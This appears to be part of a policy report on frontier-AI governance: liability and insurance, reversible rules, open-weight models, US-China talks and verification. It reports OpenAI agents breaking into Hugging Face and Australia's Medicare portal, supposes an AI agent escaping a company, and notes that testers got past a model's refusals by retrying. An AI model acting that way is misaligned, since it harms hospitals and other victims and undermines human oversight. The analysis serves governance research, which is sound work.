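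The hospitals would probably sue the developer first, most likely for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Following common industry practice doesn't necessarily count as reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owners liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo.

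Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the idea into a formula. A precaution is required if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. A court might therefore find a developer negligent for leaving out a $1 billion filter that would prevent $69 billion in expected harm. The developer could still pass a FRONTIER Act assessment without the filter if the model's benefits were large enough.

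Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force for this reason, since a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A published framework can therefore have legal force too. But the hospitals would also have to show that the harm would not have happened without the model. They might be unable to show this if the criminal used three companies' models and deleted the records.

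Strict liability would spare the hospitals part of this burden. It makes a company pay for the harm its activity causes even if the company took every reasonable precaution, so the hospitals wouldn't need to prove what went wrong inside a developer whose records they had never seen. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, but whether they would apply it to frontier AI is unsettled. The rule would also make developers pay for some accidents that nobody could have prevented.

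Approval complicates both kinds of claim. A law can treat compliance as a complete defence, as grounds for presuming that the company was careful, or as one piece of evidence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked an injured patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit by a musician who had lost her arm. The outcomes depended heavily on the statutes, because Congress had written a pre-emption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

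OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", meaning general protection from lawsuits. Khan calls this a stance and not a standard, because the blueprint doesn't settle who could sue, how careful a developer must be or what compliance would prove. The blueprint also ties accountability to "severe harms", whereas most liability law depends on how carefully the company behaved. A careless company whose model did only moderate damage might therefore escape liability.

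Suing the government or the auditor is harder. The federal government is generally immune when its officials make a policy judgement, such as how much risk to accept, but it can lose that immunity if they skip a required step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without receiving the required test data. The auditor owes its duties mainly to its client, and the FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits.

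The table shows who would bear the $100 billion if the developer and its insurer could pay $30 billion between them. The last row adds a fund that all frontier developers pay into after an accident, up to a total of $50 billion.

| Rule | Developer and insurer | Industry fund | Victims and taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is a complete defence | $0 | $0 | $100 billion |
| Negligence, and the victims can't prove it | $0 | $0 | $100 billion |
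| Negligence, and the victims prove it | $30 billion | $0 | $70 billion |
| Strict liability | $30 billion | $0 | $70 billion |
| Strict liability with an industry fund | $30 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |

Shielding audited companies from liability leads to the outcome in the table's first row. Defenders of the shield argue that companies would take audits more seriously if passing one protected them, but a developer doesn't need a reward for taking part in an audit the law requires. If courts instead treat approval as evidence, as California's SB 813 treats an audit, a careful company can defend itself and victims can still seek compensation. A developer that withheld a bad test result from the agency should lose even that benefit.

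### What insurance can and can't do

Insurers could help prevent accidents as well as pay for them. An insurer that stood to lose $5 billion would want to examine a developer's security before setting a premium, and might charge less if the developer monitored its AI agents. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well an operator manages risk, as well as whether it meets minimum requirements.

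The risk of a catastrophe is harder to price, because insurers normally work from past losses and no frontier model has caused a catastrophe. Insurers also need claims to be mostly independent, but one flaw in a widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. Many insurers would probably exclude such damage or cap the payout at a low figure.

The United States met the same difficulty with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant buys as much private insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of the other reactors contribute too. This makes about $16 billion available today, and the operators' liability is capped at that amount. The insurance also covers suppliers and others who may share the blame, so victims don't have to work out who was at fault before being paid.

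That last feature is the best part to copy for AI, because victims would be compensated without waiting for the developer, the auditor and the agency to argue over blame, which they could still settle afterwards. Kierans and colleagues also want to borrow the rule that a nuclear operator is responsible for harm by outsiders if it failed to secure its plant. A developer that failed to protect its model weights from theft would then pay for the harm the thieves caused.

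The size of the pool is a weaker point. About 95 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but there are only about five frontier developers. If each promised $10 billion, the $50 billion total would cover less than half a percent of Karnofsky's estimate of the cost of Covid-19. A cap on liability also leaves the public to bear any damage above it. Kierans and colleagues defend caps as an incentive for companies to accept certification. The public loses little from a cap if the damage runs into the trillions, since no developer could pay more than a small part of that anyway. But if the damage is $80 billion, a pool capped at $50 billion leaves $30 billion unpaid, even if the developer at fault could have covered some of it.

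Governments can also use criminal law to hold companies accountable. The Australian police have not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare break-in, and say they have not received a formal report of a crime. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an AI agent chose the target. The government is therefore considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Since 2011, Britain has used a similar offence against companies whose staff or agents pay bribes.

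Two bills in the US Congress would let people bring civil suits over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026). They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Developers and the businesses that operate the agents could both be liable. Congress would then need to say how they divide the damages, or each could blame the other.

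### What the next government can undo

A transfer of responsibility lasts only as long as the law, order or agreement behind it. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

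After Biden's order was revoked, the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept submitting models to it. These arrangements continued because they suited the companies and the new administration, but either side could have ended them. Trump's order of June 2026 is as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

Voluntary promises can end without any such formal process. Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate lasted 29 months, and the company needed no vote or permission to drop it. The White House accord of September 2026 could lapse with even less notice, because a signatory could stop hiring auditors without breaking any law.

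Statutes are harder to pass and, for the same reasons, harder to repeal. In the elections of November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would generally need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

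| Instrument | Who can end it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company | A decision by its managers or board |
| Executive order | The president | A signature |
| Federal regulation | The agency that wrote it | Usually public notice, comments and a reasoned explanation |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | A majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a signature or an override |

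If the outgoing Congress had displaced the state laws in 2026, the new majority could not have restored them without Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. The White House could not have silenced CAISI so easily if a law had given it a secure budget and a duty to publish. Khan notes that pre-emption and the design of institutions are the hardest parts to revisit once they are law, which is a reason to write them last or give them an expiry date.

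A change in control of Congress can affect what the public learns before any law changes. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' oversight plans cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and from January their committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas. A new cross-party House caucus also intends to assess incidents and inform Congress. States may act even sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more states, so a federal law that displaced state rules might soon displace many more than three.

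A statute can also become less effective without being repealed. If Congress created a testing agency with $100 million a year and later cut that to $10 million, the agency would keep its legal powers but lose most of its ability to use them. A president can also leave its top post empty. Fees from developers would partly protect the budget, and if state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, some states could continue enforcement when an administration had no interest in it.

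Expected reversals also do damage, because a developer that thinks a security rule will disappear in two years has little reason to begin an upgrade that takes 18 months. But permanence isn't always an advantage, since a threshold can become outdated within a year. Congress could put the agency's powers and the duty to report in a statute and leave the thresholds to regulations, which the agency can change after public comment.

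## What can one country's arrangement not reach?

Even a law that outlasts several governments binds only the companies and people the country can enforce it against. A government can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download, and it has little power over a developer in Beijing. Most countries also have no frontier developer to regulate, so they depend on decisions made in the United States or China.

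### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publication is irreversible because anyone can copy the weights, change them and run them on a private computer. The developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusals also give little protection. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

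A government could require a test before a domestic company publishes a model's weights, but the strongest open models of 2026 mostly come from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Some of these models also fall below the compute thresholds in current laws. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. That is just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can designate smaller models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary testing programme left out open models.

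How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. This estimate favors open models, because Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 percent of statistical resamples. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months.

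UK AISI measured only hacking. It tested models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into.

| Measurement in 2026 | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AISI, summer | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI, summer | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
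| Epoch AI, October | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. It may have widened again since spring, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps. UK AISI's comparison could not yet test open models against those jumps. UK AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and the result was one of the few from CAISI to become public after June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model beat the previous open models but was far behind the leading American ones at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. It did not refuse to help with the attacks.

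The general lag may also be longer than four months. Epoch AI can't score models that closed developers haven't released, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

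### What four months can buy

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January that is very good at finding software flaws, and an open model matches it on 1 May. An agency that blocks the American model's release can't delay the open model by much. It might delay it a little, because open developers can train their models on the answers of closed models that have been released.

| Decision on the American model | When defenders get this ability | When criminals get it | Defenders' head start |
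|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, with safeguards | 1 January | Between 1 January and 1 May, depending on the safeguards | 0 to 4 months |
| Release to vetted defenders only | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
| Block for everyone | 1 May | 1 May | None |

A complete block still gives defenders time for ordinary precautions, such as replacing old software, but it denies them the best tool for finding what to fix. For hacking, a veto therefore does more good if the agency gives defenders early access to the model, even though it might show favouritism in choosing them.

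Four months is also short for this kind of work. A hospital that needs six months to replace its systems would finish in time with a seven-month lag, but not with a four-month one. After developers fix a flaw, users still have to install the repair. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 per release.

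A delay without better defences achieves very little. If an open model brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every month, the chance over five years is 45 percent. Postponing the model's release by four months cuts that to 43 percent. If defenders use the four months to halve the monthly risk, it falls to 24 percent. Defenders may be able to do this against hacking, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer than four months, so the same delay helps less against biological weapons.

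Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue may be right about technology companies with their own security teams, which can start using a new open model overnight, and Papadatos may be right about most hospitals, which have nobody to do that.

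### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

The standard objection to domestic rules is that American developers would obey them while Chinese developers caught up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of it on 20 November when he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

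American models lead Chinese ones, but not by much. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Alibaba's closed model, Qwen 3.6 Max, scored 150.2, which suggests that Chinese companies were not keeping much better models closed. Since the leading open models are Chinese, a lag of four to seven months is also a fair estimate of how far China trails the best released American models.

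How much a rule shortens this lead depends on what it delays. A 60-day review before release delays sales but lets research continue, so it may barely shorten the lead. A 60-day wait before staff can use each new model to build the next one, the kind of rule Amodei wants, could delay every generation. If the American lead were six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, three such waits would use it up. That is the worst case, because American researchers could do other work while they waited, and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

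Another problem with the objection is that the danger can come from the leading country as well as from those behind it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and an American lead does not protect anyone from accidents at American companies. A lead is useful for safety mainly because a country can give up some of it to be more careful.

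Chip controls could lengthen the lead. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" and that China had ordered few H200s. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia had halted shipments, so the small number of orders is weak evidence of low demand. They add that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped.

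Until recently, Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule issued on 16 November requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years. So the controls may give American safety rules more time, but the American government has not decided how much it wants. The controls also don't affect model weights that are already public.

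Another reply is that Chinese developers face their own rules, including a government test before many public launches. But the test mostly covers content and doesn't clearly stop a company from publishing weights for foreigners to download. The rules therefore weaken the claim that Chinese developers face no restraint, but they don't show that the restraint is the kind needed for frontier safety.

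The best reply may be that both governments would suffer from an accident. An AI agent that escapes from a company in either country could attack hospitals in both. Their shared interest in preventing this has led to talks, but so far to few commitments.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue it and set up a channel for incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing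 called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November".

Describing the American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

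Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

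The separate exchange was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. It may have taken place without an announcement, or the US government may count the Shenzhen summit as meeting its deadline.

The arrangement is fragile because it is part of the trade talks. A dispute over chips could interrupt it, and China has already threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Governments can also use the incident channel to report only the incidents they know about. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of the Medicare portal, American officials could have had nothing to report for weeks unless the hospital had noticed first.

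### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments are not part of these talks and have no frontier developer to regulate. Their hospitals, banks and ministries use models that an American company can withdraw or the US government can cut off, as it did when its June directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. No other government had a formal say in that decision.

The EU has the most leverage of these outsiders because companies want its customers. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, including $20 billion in the EU. The maximum fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be $3 billion, but an order to withdraw its models would put all $20 billion at risk. The developer would therefore probably accept quite expensive safety requirements to stay. Customers everywhere would benefit if it complied by training a safer model, since it would be unlikely to train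 a more dangerous version for other markets. But if it complied by releasing the model later in Europe, only Europeans would be protected.

By controlling market access, the EU can influence the models a company sells in Europe, but it has much less influence over what the company does with a model in California before selling it. Blocking a model also hurts Europeans who rely on it, and the harm grows each year as they become more dependent, so a threat to block a chatbot is more believable than a threat to block the software that runs a hospital's appointments.

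Britain's leverage comes from UK AISI's skill at finding faults, but it lasts only as long as developers keep inviting the institute to test their models. The exception is open models, which the institute can download and test without permission.

Some other countries control something the developers need. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest features on them. Either government could in theory slow every frontier developer at once, but doing so would damage its own largest company and anger the United States, which Taiwan relies on for its defence. Malaysia and Brazil can offer land and electricity for data centres, but under the November rule many of the chips inside need an American licence.

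A country with none of these advantages can still punish a company for harm done on its territory, as Australia plans to. It could also use open models so that it no longer depends on the US for access. UK AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights, since nobody can change or withdraw a model that runs on the user's own computers. A health ministry that installed GLM-5.2 would be some months behind the most advanced models, but it could keep using the model whatever the American or Chinese government decided.

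Each time the United States cuts foreigners off from a closed model, it gives them another reason to build on open Chinese models, which have fewer safeguards and cannot be recalled. Guaranteeing allies access, or giving them a vote in a multinational laboratory, would weaken that reason.

### What would an agreement have to verify?

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared rule on that would be easier to check than one on military decisions, but each country would still have to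 learn a good deal about the other's companies.

| Promise | What the other country would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish the weights of a model that fails an agreed test | Published models, which it can download and test | Nobody can undo a violation |
| To report serious incidents | Whether there were incidents that nobody reported | The developer itself may not know |
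| To test models before release | That the company tested the same model it released, and tested it properly | Inspectors might learn trade secrets |
| To limit the size of training runs | How many chips exist and what they are doing | Hidden data centres |
| To keep humans in military decisions | Orders and software inside the armed forces | No army will open these to a rival |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how countries could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One example is a rule that companies may deploy powerful models widely only after an evaluation has found the risks manageable. The paper describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower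 programmes.

Using several methods helps because a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each of the six had a 40 percent chance of exposing a forbidden training run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 95 percent. That chance would be lower if one trick could defeat several methods at once, such as moving the work to chips that the inspectors don't know about.

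A very large training run is difficult to hide. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training.

| Training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in American state laws | About 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, the estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro | 281 days | 28 days | 3 days |

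A country that hid 1,000 chips could not train a model at the American threshold in any useful time, but it could train one like V4-Pro in about nine months. Inspectors would therefore have to find smaller data centres as training became more efficient, and at some point there might be too many to watch. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so this kind of inspection would not stop anyone from using weights that are already public.

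Baker and colleagues warn that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attempt to defeat them. They also want protections against abuse, because equipment that shows inspectors what every large data centre is doing could give great power to whoever controls it. The United States and China could start with the promise about publishing weights, which needs none of this equipment. Each country could test the other's open models on the day they appeared, as UK AISI already does with China's.
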